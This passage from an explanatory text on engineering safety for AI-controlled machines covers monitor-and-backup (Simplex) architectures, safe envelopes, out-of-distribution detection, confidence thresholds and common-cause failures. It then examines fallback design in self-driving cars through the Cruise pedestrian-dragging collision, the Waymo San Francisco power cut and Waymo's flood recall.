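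Computers can find some failures that people overlook. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that changes how other road users move in a simulation until a self-driving system does badly. The changes made collisions almost five times as common. After the researchers retrained the system on the difficult cases, it still crashed in 17.7 percent of them. A similar search on a system that detects runways found failures in 57 percent of the cases it tried, compared with 0.6 percent for random sampling. But these searches can vary only what the simulator contains, so they will not find a problem with Onewheels if the simulator doesn't include them.

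A system can also try to recognise that an object is new. This is unreliable, because a network learns the features it needs to tell familiar objects apart, and these may not distinguish an unfamiliar object from the familiar ones. In an experiment by Dietterich and a colleague, a network trained on six kinds of object placed many images of four new kinds among the familiar ones. The National Academies add that nobody can check before release whether the novelties used in testing resemble the ones a system will encounter.

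They recommend that engineers keep looking for new failures after release. Engineers should find out what the system encountered, collect data on it, retrain the detector and, if necessary, change the planner. Dietterich also wants them to count near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses break no rule. Suppose a car must keep two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps clear just in time. The car's log shows that it kept its distance. To detect the near miss, the software has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped.

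The grocery company could do this by replaying each encounter as if the person had kept walking straight. It would need a record from something other than the detector, because a replay built from the detector's own record would leave out anyone it missed. The company would also have to keep engineers available to change the design, which Dietterich regards as never finished. Finding a failure does not guarantee a quick repair, as Waymo's closed-lane incidents showed.

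Learning from use is a good answer to the objection when the first unforeseen failure is likely to be mild. If a robot moving at walking pace hits someone, it will usually only bruise them, and the company can then fix the cause. A car at 50 km/h may kill the first person it fails to recognise, so its designers also need safeguards that work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the failure, such as a brake that responds to any solid object in the car's path, however the detector classifies it.

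## Monitors and backup controllers

A machine can be run most of the time by a complex controller, with a monitor that checks during operation whether that controller should stay in charge and a simpler backup controller that takes over when it should not. A brake that responds to any solid object, however the detector classifies it, is a small example of this design.

The design has several names. The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced it for control systems as the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that it was first meant to let engineers try out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical equipment. Aviation engineers call it run-time assurance, because checks during operation replace some of the evidence about the complex part that they would otherwise need beforehand. Winther and Fredriksen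 use the term "safety bag" for an architecture that keeps a failing AI from putting the system into a hazardous state.

### One cycle of the loop

The software that controls a robot or a chemical plant repeats the same steps many times a second. It reads the sensors, and the AI proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle. The monitor then checks the command or the state of the machine. If the check succeeds, the software sends the AI's command to the motors; otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

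Nesti and colleagues built this loop for a small wheeled rover and for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The neural network ran under Linux, and the monitor and backup ran on the same chip in a separate partition whose operating system could guarantee timing. A crash or cyberattack on the Linux side should leave the monitor working, and the backup can step in if the neural network's output arrives too late.

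The backup can be far less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex, because the backup only has to maintain or restore safety. The delivery robot's backup has to be able to stop the robot but doesn't need to find a customer's door.

A backup controller can rescue a machine only from some states. A simple controller can straighten a pendulum that leans slightly, but not one that leans past a certain angle. A controller's "region of attraction" is the set of states from which it is certain to recover, and the monitor has to switch to the backup while the machine is still inside this region. For simple machines, engineers can calculate a region that is sure to lie within the real one. For complicated machines, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from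 Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing time and caution. The computer can calculate the region during operation, which may take too long, or use a rougher region that engineers calculated in advance, which makes the monitor switch more often than necessary.

The monitor also decides when to return control to the AI. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, the AI may push the machine straight back over the limit, and the two controllers will keep alternating. Nesti and colleagues warn that this can make the machine unstable. One remedy is to use a stricter threshold for returning control to the AI. The delivery robot might switch to its backup when it has less than 0.95 metres of clear space, and return to the AI only when it has more than 1.5 metres.

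### Adding AI to a control system that already works

Winther and Fredriksen propose two architectures, both of which start from an existing control system with a good record. In the first, the plant also has an independent safety function, like the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The designers add an AI and a monitor, and keep the old control logic as the backup. In each cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the old logic to control the process in the next cycle. If both let the process approach a dangerous state, the safety function shuts it down.

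The monitor in this architecture is there to keep the plant running, but it also reduces how often the safety layer has to act. In the earlier example, an erratic AI triggered the safety layer once a day, which led to an accident about every 27 years. If a monitor handed control to the old logic in time on 99 of every 100 days, there would be an accident about every 2,700 years.

The argument that the plant is safe hardly changes. The designers have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function, for example by overwriting its settings. They already had to show this for the old control logic, so Winther and Fredriksen expect no serious difficulty.

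In the second architecture, the plant has no independent safety function, and the old control logic keeps the process safe by itself. Once the AI is in charge, the monitor and the old logic together have to provide all the safety. The designers must prove three claims:

1. The monitor detects when the system leaves its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
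3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old control logic to fail at this.

A heated tank illustrates the first claim. Suppose the tank becomes dangerous at 100 °C, the AI can heat it by at most 2 degrees a minute, and the monitor checks it once a minute. The temperature rises another 5 degrees after the old logic turns off the heating. The monitor then has to switch to the old logic at 93 °C or below. If the AI could heat the tank by 20 degrees a minute, the monitor would have to switch at 75 °C or below. Winther and Fredriksen think the key question for this architecture is how fast a system can change state.

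The second claim is harder to prove than the old logic's record suggests, because that record comes from running the plant continuously, mostly in ordinary conditions. As a backup, the old logic takes over only when the process is already near its limit, perhaps in a state that it would never have caused. Winther and Fredriksen recognise that designers have to show the old logic is safe in this new role. The third claim covers less obvious dangers, such as the AI using up the reserve of cooling water before the old logic needs it.

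Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first architecture but consider the second workable in many situations. A new robot or self-driving car usually has no older controller with a long safety record, so its designers have to build and test the backup as well. They also have to choose what triggers it.

### Safe envelopes

A monitor can check whether the machine is inside a safe envelope, a set of states in which the backup can still prevent harm. One of the simplest envelopes is a geofence, a boundary that a drone may not cross. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that conventional navigation equipment can check a geofence and conventional guidance can turn the drone back, so the whole safeguard works without AI.

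For a car, the most important envelope is the distance it needs to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

The monitor brakes when the clear distance ahead falls to this figure plus a margin. Part of the margin has to cover the distance the car travels between checks, which is 1.5 metres if the monitor checks ten times a second. The envelope also depends on the road. On a wet surface that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop.

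This check is useless if it relies on a detector that missed the obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model" of the world. If a car has stopped 25 metres ahead and the detector does not report it, the monitor finds no obstacle within 26.25 metres and lets the AI drive on.

The monitor therefore needs its own way of finding obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design that uses lidar and a conventional program that groups the measured points into objects. The program cannot tell a pedestrian from a post, but its behaviour is simple enough to analyse. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

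*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be.

This guarantee gives the car a maximum safe speed. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.2 metres, the program would be guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.8 metres high from 30 metres away. With the reaction time and braking above, a car travelling at about 16 m/s (58 km/h) could stop within that distance. Above that speed, the AI might still detect the obstacle in time, but the backup would no longer be guaranteed to.

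Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. They recorded the commands that a neural driving system gave on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle in the lane to simulate the system failing to see it. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the lidar check and in none of the ten runs with it. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

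Braking is also the wrong response to some dangers, and a car with a perfect braking envelope can still pull out in front of a lorry. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can write an envelope for every danger, so a monitor might instead check whether the AI's input resembles its training data. Machine-learning researchers call an input that differs too much from that data "out of distribution" and have developed many programs to detect such inputs.

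It matters whether an unfamiliar input is outside the system's operating domain, its training data, or what it learned from that data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that the training images cover, because of how its developers trained it.

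*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate monitor for each of these problems. The researchers built all three for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approach the system was designed for. Another measures four properties of each image, including brightness and how many edges are visible, and flags extreme values. The third checks the network's internal signals for patterns that did not occur when the network was right. The researchers then added fog, blur and noise to the images. The first monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

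Detectors of unfamiliar images still miss many of them when they differ only subtly from familiar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from a standard test set that people had wrongly assigned to one of its 1,000 classes, including a fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". The researchers tested many combinations of image classifiers and detection methods, each set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. Every combination also accepted at least 51 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Among classifiers trained only on the 1,000 classes, the lowest rate was 64.4 percent.

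These images are unusually difficult because each had already misled a human. On an older test set, one leading classifier's error rate was less than a third as high. But in *ICONIC-444* (2026), the best method for a task involving almonds also wrongly accepted 93 percent of images of rye flakes at the same setting. The 95 percent setting would also be impractical for the delivery robot, because rejecting 5 percent of familiar images at ten images a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

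Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would be an imperfect monitor, because a model can handle unfamiliar images correctly and still fail on familiar ones. A pedestrian detector may work well in its first snowfall and then miss someone on an ordinary sunny street. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested an object detector that found 64.3 percent of the people in a large set of everyday photographs. They used three standard methods to reject unfamiliar-looking images, setting each to reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images that remained, the detector found between 65.1 and 65.5 percent of the people. Nearly all its misses were in images that the methods had not rejected.

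An envelope strictly enforces a few limits, while a check for unfamiliar inputs covers almost anything but provides only weak enforcement. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same trade-off for safeguards on conversational AI.

### Confidence and abstention

A monitor can also estimate how likely the AI is to be right. If the likelihood is too low, the monitor can abstain, which means withholding the AI's output and using the fallback instead.

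How likely is likely enough depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the output is right, *E* the cost of acting on a wrong output and *F* the cost of the fallback. Acting on the output has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. The system should therefore abstain when

(1 − *p*) × *E* > *F*

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *F*/*E*. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as the fallback, the AI should stay in charge only when *p* is above 0.999.

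The comparison between an error and the fallback must include any harm the fallback itself may do. A short stop has almost no downside for the delivery robot, so the 1,000 to 1 ratio is plausible. Braking hard on a motorway is dangerous for a car. If that made an error only ten times as bad as the fallback, the threshold would fall to 0.9. The right threshold depends on the whole machine and its surroundings, so a model's developer cannot set it without knowing both.

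The rule works only if *p* is a real probability, so the network's confidence scores have to be calibrated. For instance, 90 percent of the outputs with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Suppose outputs with a score of 0.999 are right only 99 percent of the time. At a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, acting on them costs ten times as much on average as using the fallback, but the monitor doesn't intervene.

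Developers can check calibration on test images and correct the scores if needed. Checking very high scores takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, developers would need 3,000 outputs in the highest-scoring group without a single error to show that the group's error rate is at most one in 1,000. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) notes that detectors in self-driving cars may be overconfident when they report an unknown kind of object as a familiar one.

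A useful score also has to separate the outputs that are probably wrong from the rest, and good calibration does not guarantee this. For example, a detector that is right 99 percent of the time and gives every output a score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but the robot would never move with a threshold of 0.999 and would never abstain with a threshold of 0.98.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, shows how much this separation can vary. One program examined network traffic for attacks, including types missing from its training data, and was wrong in about 12.3 percent of cases. Adding a wrapper that withheld an output if the input looked unfamiliar or the confidence was low reduced wrong outputs to 2.3 percent of all cases. However, the wrapper withheld 24.5 percent of outputs, and more than half of those were correct. On another dataset, about air and oil leaks,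 a different check reduced errors from 12.6 to 0.1 percent and withheld almost no correct outputs. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 worked worst overall, withholding 62 percent of one program's outputs and almost none of some others'.

A more basic problem is that confidence scores don't cover missed pedestrians, because the detector scores only the people it reports. The monitor needs an estimate of whether the detector has missed anyone in the whole image.

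Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor to make this estimate. They ran the detector on images in which they knew where the people were, and labelled each image by whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor learned to predict these labels by comparing the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. At the same 5 percent rate of false alarms, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 65 percent with the checks for unfamiliar images. It still missed about one person in six. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and the delay leaves the car less distance in which to stop.

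### When one cause defeats both

Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error in one decision in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of these errors. If the two fail independently, the share of decisions in which an error gets through is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose that 10 percent of the AI's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a dirty lens on a camera that both of them use. The monitor misses all of those and one in 100 of the others, so the share becomes

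10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

That is about eleven times as many. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The table gives the number of errors that get through per million decisions, for this monitor and for one a hundred times better.

| Share of AI errors that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
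|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 109 | 100 |

A better monitor hardly helps when a tenth of the errors have a cause that affects both the monitor and the component it checks. Designers would gain much more by giving the monitor its own sensor.

Butler and Finelli found that checking independence takes as much testing as checking the whole system's failure rate, so nobody can simply measure the shared fraction and put it into the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong reason to expect independence, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They accept evidence that a group of perception systems is usually more reliable than its individual members, but it is difficult to show how much more reliable a particular combination is.

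Zimmermann and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor's benefit can shrink when it is most needed. They tested their monitor, without adjusting it, on images unlike its training data. It had reduced the share of people missed in accepted images by 57 percent on ordinary photographs, but the reduction was only 16 percent on images with rain, snow or fog. Across all six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and tattoos, the detector found only 29 percent of people, and the monitor reduced the share of misses by about 7 percent. The monitor uses the detector's internal signals, so it is not surprising that both perform poorly on the same images.

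Different kinds of sensor share fewer causes of failure than two networks that use the same camera. Low sun can wash out a camera image, but lidar supplies its own light. Thick fog or dirt can still affect both. Combining the sensors' readings in software can also create a new common failure.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar 5.2 seconds before. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and kept switching priority between sensors, so it never determined where she was going. They call this a particularly poor way of combining sensors and say that newer methods are better, but that nobody yet knows how to assure them. A separate check for any solid object ahead would not have needed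 to classify her.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee no longer holds if the monitor uses anything that the AI's obstacle detector also depends on, so they forbid such sharing. For example, if the same program cleans the sensor data for both, a fault in that program can hide an obstacle from both.

Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the AI's estimate of where the lanes are, because the obstacle detector does not depend on that estimate. This independence is weaker than it sounds, because in their test both outputs came from one neural network that used the same camera and lidar, so the same bad weather could spoil both. If the network misses a stopped car and also puts the lane in the wrong place, the monitor may ignore an obstacle it would otherwise have braked for. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they give up a little robustness for fewer unnecessary stops.

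### The costs of a monitor

In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was no danger. In an example run, the basic lidar check unnecessarily braked the car to a standstill. The version with lane information only released the accelerator, and the car finished its route. When real dangers are rare, even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms, so the response to an alarm should be as mild as safety allows.

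Nuclear plants deal with this with several layers of control. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that brings the plant back within safe limits while it keeps running, and a shutdown system as the last resort. They suggest something similar for cars. Suppose the AI classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency brake that detects only an obstruction would brake hard at the last moment. A cautious middle layer could change lanes earlier, so the emergency brake would rarely have to act.

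Designers can also reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for more evidence, but then it may switch too late. If the monitor checks ten times a second and brakes only after five alarms in a row, it can add up to half a second of delay. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres in half a second. If the car should have started its emergency stop 26.25 metres from an obstacle but starts it at 18.75 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

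Dario and colleagues judge monitors by how much danger they remove, how much remains, and how much useful operation they prevent. For every 100 cases in Zoppi and colleagues' network-traffic test, the wrapper removed about ten errors, left two and withheld 14 correct answers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of withholding an answer.

A monitor also limits how useful the AI can be, as Winther and Fredriksen point out about checks on outputs. Suppose the AI can safely follow another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, because it detects that the other car is moving and will need some distance to stop. A monitor that treats every obstacle as stationary requires 26.25 metres, so it brakes. Improving the AI would not change this. The designers could reduce the minimum gap to 7.5 metres with a rule that assumes the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and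 will brake no harder than 6 m/s². But that rule would be wrong if the car ahead hit a stationary lorry and stopped almost at once.

Bansal and colleagues propose a way to recover some of the lost usefulness. When the monitor rejects a command, it sends the AI the limit that the command broke, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. The backup takes over only if the new plan also fails the check. In a second simulator, with planning software that could accept these messages, the car reached its destination in a significant share of the runs instead of stopping behind the obstacle. The new plan has to pass the same check as the old one, so the car can do more without relying more on the AI. However, replanning uses up some of the safety margin, so the monitor has to start the exchange while the backup can still stop the car.

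## Fallback in self-driving vehicles

When a self-driving car switches control from its AI to a backup, the backup still has to get the car somewhere safe. Simply braking can leave it stopped across a junction, in front of a lorry or in the path of an ambulance.

### Who performs the fallback

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises and serves as the fallback. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes the driver's duty as monitoring the car continuously and being ready to take control at any time. At level 3, the person may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals. At level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, the car performs the fallback itself, and there may be nobody on board who can drive.

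The fallback begins when a failure prevents the car from driving reliably, or when the car leaves its operating domain. If nobody takes over, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of rules that the state adopted in April, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

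Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not have minimal risk in any objective sense, and that the SAE document defining the term disclaims any safety scope. Bloomfield and Rushby give a stopped train as an example of a safe failure. Railway signals keep other trains away from it, but a car stopped in a traffic lane has only its hazard lights to warn other drivers.

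### A ladder of responses

Stopping in place is one of several fallback options for a car. The table lists the main ones and what has to keep working for each.

| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and carry on | Power, brakes, steering, perception good enough for the lower speed | Faster traffic comes up behind, or the danger ahead requires a stop |
| Leave the route | The same, plus a map and the car's own position | The detour is outside the operating domain |
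| Pull over | Power, brakes, steering, a map, a clear view beside and behind the car | Someone is next to the car or under it |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and a little steering | Other vehicles hit the car or cannot get past |
| Ask remote staff | Power, cameras, a radio link, a free member of staff | Nobody answers |

Stopping in the lane requires the least capability, so it may be the only option left after a serious failure. Designers can have the car store a short stopping path and update it several times a second, so that it can follow the last stored path even if its cameras fail. Leaving the route requires much more capability. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that a lorry sent on a detour may end up outside its operating domain and have to move to a minimal risk condition there.

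California's draft distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice, or tells it to stop. The car still needs its own perception when an assistant advises it, because it has to carry out the manoeuvre itself. It also needs something safe to do until the answer comes, so asking for help is not a complete fallback.

On a freeway, stopping can be more dangerous than driving on. Suppose a car loses some of its sensors in a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour at 110 km/h. If it stops there and waits 20 minutes for a recovery crew, 400 vehicles have to brake or steer around it. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 124 metres to stop. If the car instead continues at 60 km/h to an exit two kilometres away, only about 18 vehicles catch up with it, and each needs a gap of about 37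 metres to slow to its speed.

Driving on is better than stopping only if the car can still follow its lane and detect what is ahead. Designers therefore have to choose a response for each combination of failure and road, because a single rule such as "when in doubt, stop" will be wrong for some of them.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

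Koopman reconstructs these events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pull-over was a deliberate safety feature. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose whether to pull out of traffic or stay put based on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

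Exponent identified three errors behind this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car did not detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The first two errors are connected because the software inferred the type of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just beforehand. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. At such close range, the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view. The fallback therefore relied on a perception system that had just lost track of her.

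The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. The car had also recorded her a few metres away moments earlier, before she disappeared from its tracking. Koopman argues that her disappearance alone should have kept the car still until remote staff approved a move.

A check that did not depend on recognising a person limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, one wheel spun, and the software responded to the slip by gradually stopping the car. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

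The driving software also made mistakes. The car accelerated towards the woman while she was crossing its lane, and did not react when the other car hit her. It would have had time to avoid her completely if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. These mistakes are separate from the fault in the fallback, because a better fallback would have prevented the dragging even if the car had still hit her.

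Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was a case for the kind of analysis that ISO 21448 requires. An analysis of the fallback should identify when pulling over would be dangerous, and a person under the car is one of the first cases to consider for any car that has just hit something. Some Cruise staff considered the scenario too far-fetched to plan for, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". That may be fair for the sequence of events that put her under the car, but the analysis does not need to predict that sequence to identify the danger.

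Cruise recalled the software in all 950 units of its driverless system. It changed how the software chose its response and installed the update in its supervised test cars. With the update, the car would have stayed still on October 2. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) ended the federal investigation in January 2025. By then Cruise had ceased operating, and none of its software was in use on public roads.

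Koopman recommends that a self-driving car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. He suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis pushed Cruise towards clearing the road quickly. In this case, waiting would have caused almost no delay. Within five seconds of the impact, staff could see and hear what had happened over a video and audio connection, but the car was already moving by then.

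### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go and waits for the reply. Cars waiting for remote staff blocked streets across the city.

This worked most of the time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests than usual, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

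Waiting was reasonable for each car, because it is safer than driving into a junction on a guess. The fault was that hundreds of cars relied on the same group of people. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, who take 30 seconds per request and so can answer 2,400 an hour. If each car normally sends one request per hour of driving, the staff are busy a third of the time. Suppose a power cut raises that to four requests per hour of driving. The queue grows until about 200 cars are waiting, because the 600 still moving then send 2,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. Each waiting car blocks its junction for about five minutes.

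With half as many cars, the same power cut would produce at most 1,600 requests an hour, and the queue would stay short. A fallback that passes every test on a small fleet can therefore fail on a large one. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they had been effective in smaller outages.

The power cut was a common-cause failure, because it affected the traffic lights and also weakened other things the fallback needed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks, which cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, not to lost connections. Waymo's own buildings also lost power, which is why it had begun returning cars to its depot at about 3 pm.

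In a later filing, Waymo counted 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo argues that the total overstates its cars' effect on traffic because it includes stops in ordinary congestion and stops away from dark signals.

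The consequences are clearer in the city's account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a third held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency admits that its records were not designed to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the power cut, and believes busy staff left many incidents unreported.

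Waymo's hotline for first responders, a second shared resource, also had too little capacity. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In June, the city's dispatchers had already called the hotline five times without an effective response.

Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or return to a depot. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat every car as independent.

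Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Both changes should help in the next power cut. However, fewer confirmations mean that the software makes more decisions at junctions without a check, and the blackout marking will not help if something other than a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

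Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay. Apollo Go had a similar problem in April 2026, when more than a hundred of its robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China.

### Waymo's flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

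The car's perception had worked, but its response was wrong. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but deep water requires stopping or turning back. The choice is difficult because the car has to make it early. At 64 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and wet-road braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 49 metres to stop, and the depth of water is hard to judge from that distance. If the cars stopped for every large puddle, a rainstorm could leave many of them stationary at once. A stopped car may also be unsafe if the water is still rising.

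Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure on the day of the incident, narrowed their operating domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted in May that the final remedy was still under development.

This measure was quick and did not require the cars to judge water any better, but it depended on somebody knowing where flooding was likely. On May 20, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. The storm had flooded the street before the National Weather Service issued any warning, and Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on such alerts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one of the newspaper's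 videographers spent two and a half hours on a commute that normally takes 20 minutes because her Waymo got stuck three times.

The interim measure placed limits on driving but did not give the cars a new ability to stop for water, and the recall concerned faster roads. The Next Web is therefore a little unfair in calling the measure a software patch that didn't work, though the incident showed that the limits were too narrow. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as it had already done in San Antonio.

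Reducing the operating domain is a good interim measure when the company can predict the danger, as when freeway closures led Waymo to take its cars off freeways in November. The car also needs its own response to dangers that arrive without warning.

### Designing and testing the fallback

A fallback needs its own hazard analysis because each response can create a new hazard. The team can apply the questions from STPA to commands such as "pull over", "stay put" and "wait for staff". Pulling over is dangerous if a person is under the car, staying put is dangerous in rising water, and waiting is dangerous if nobody answers. In each case, the car needs another response to switch to and a trigger for the switch that will still work in that situation.

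Some triggers can be simple and do not require the car to recognise a person in the middle of a crash. A timer can detect an unanswered request. In San Francisco, the slipping wheel indicated that something was obstructing the Cruise car. The software can also check a stored record to see whether a pedestrian was close by before a collision, even if the sensors no longer detect anyone.

Even a fallback needs some perception, because pulling over requires some knowledge of what is beside the car. If the failure has made that knowledge doubtful, the software should choose a response that needs less of it. After a collision, that usually means staying put.

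The Cruise collision is an argument for waiting for remote staff, and the power cut seems to be an argument against it. The two are compatible because collisions are much rarer than dark signals. NHTSA's review of Cruise's records found five collisions with pedestrians, while Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals in one day. Requiring approval before a car moves after a collision would take very little staff time, but requiring it at dark signals could overwhelm the staff, and a car that had hit someone might then have to wait behind hundreds of routine requests. Collisions should therefore go to the front of the queue, and cars making routine requests need a fallback if no answer comes, such as moving to the kerb while the way is clear.

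Designers also have to test the fallback with many cars at once, because a simulation of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco. They could simulate the whole fleet in a power cut, with a fixed number of remote staff, poor mobile coverage and depots partly out of action. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that suit the size of their fleets and to test them with the city, including on the road where the city asks for it. It also wants companies to update the plans as their fleets grow, since more cars can lengthen the queue for remote staff.

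### What the rules require

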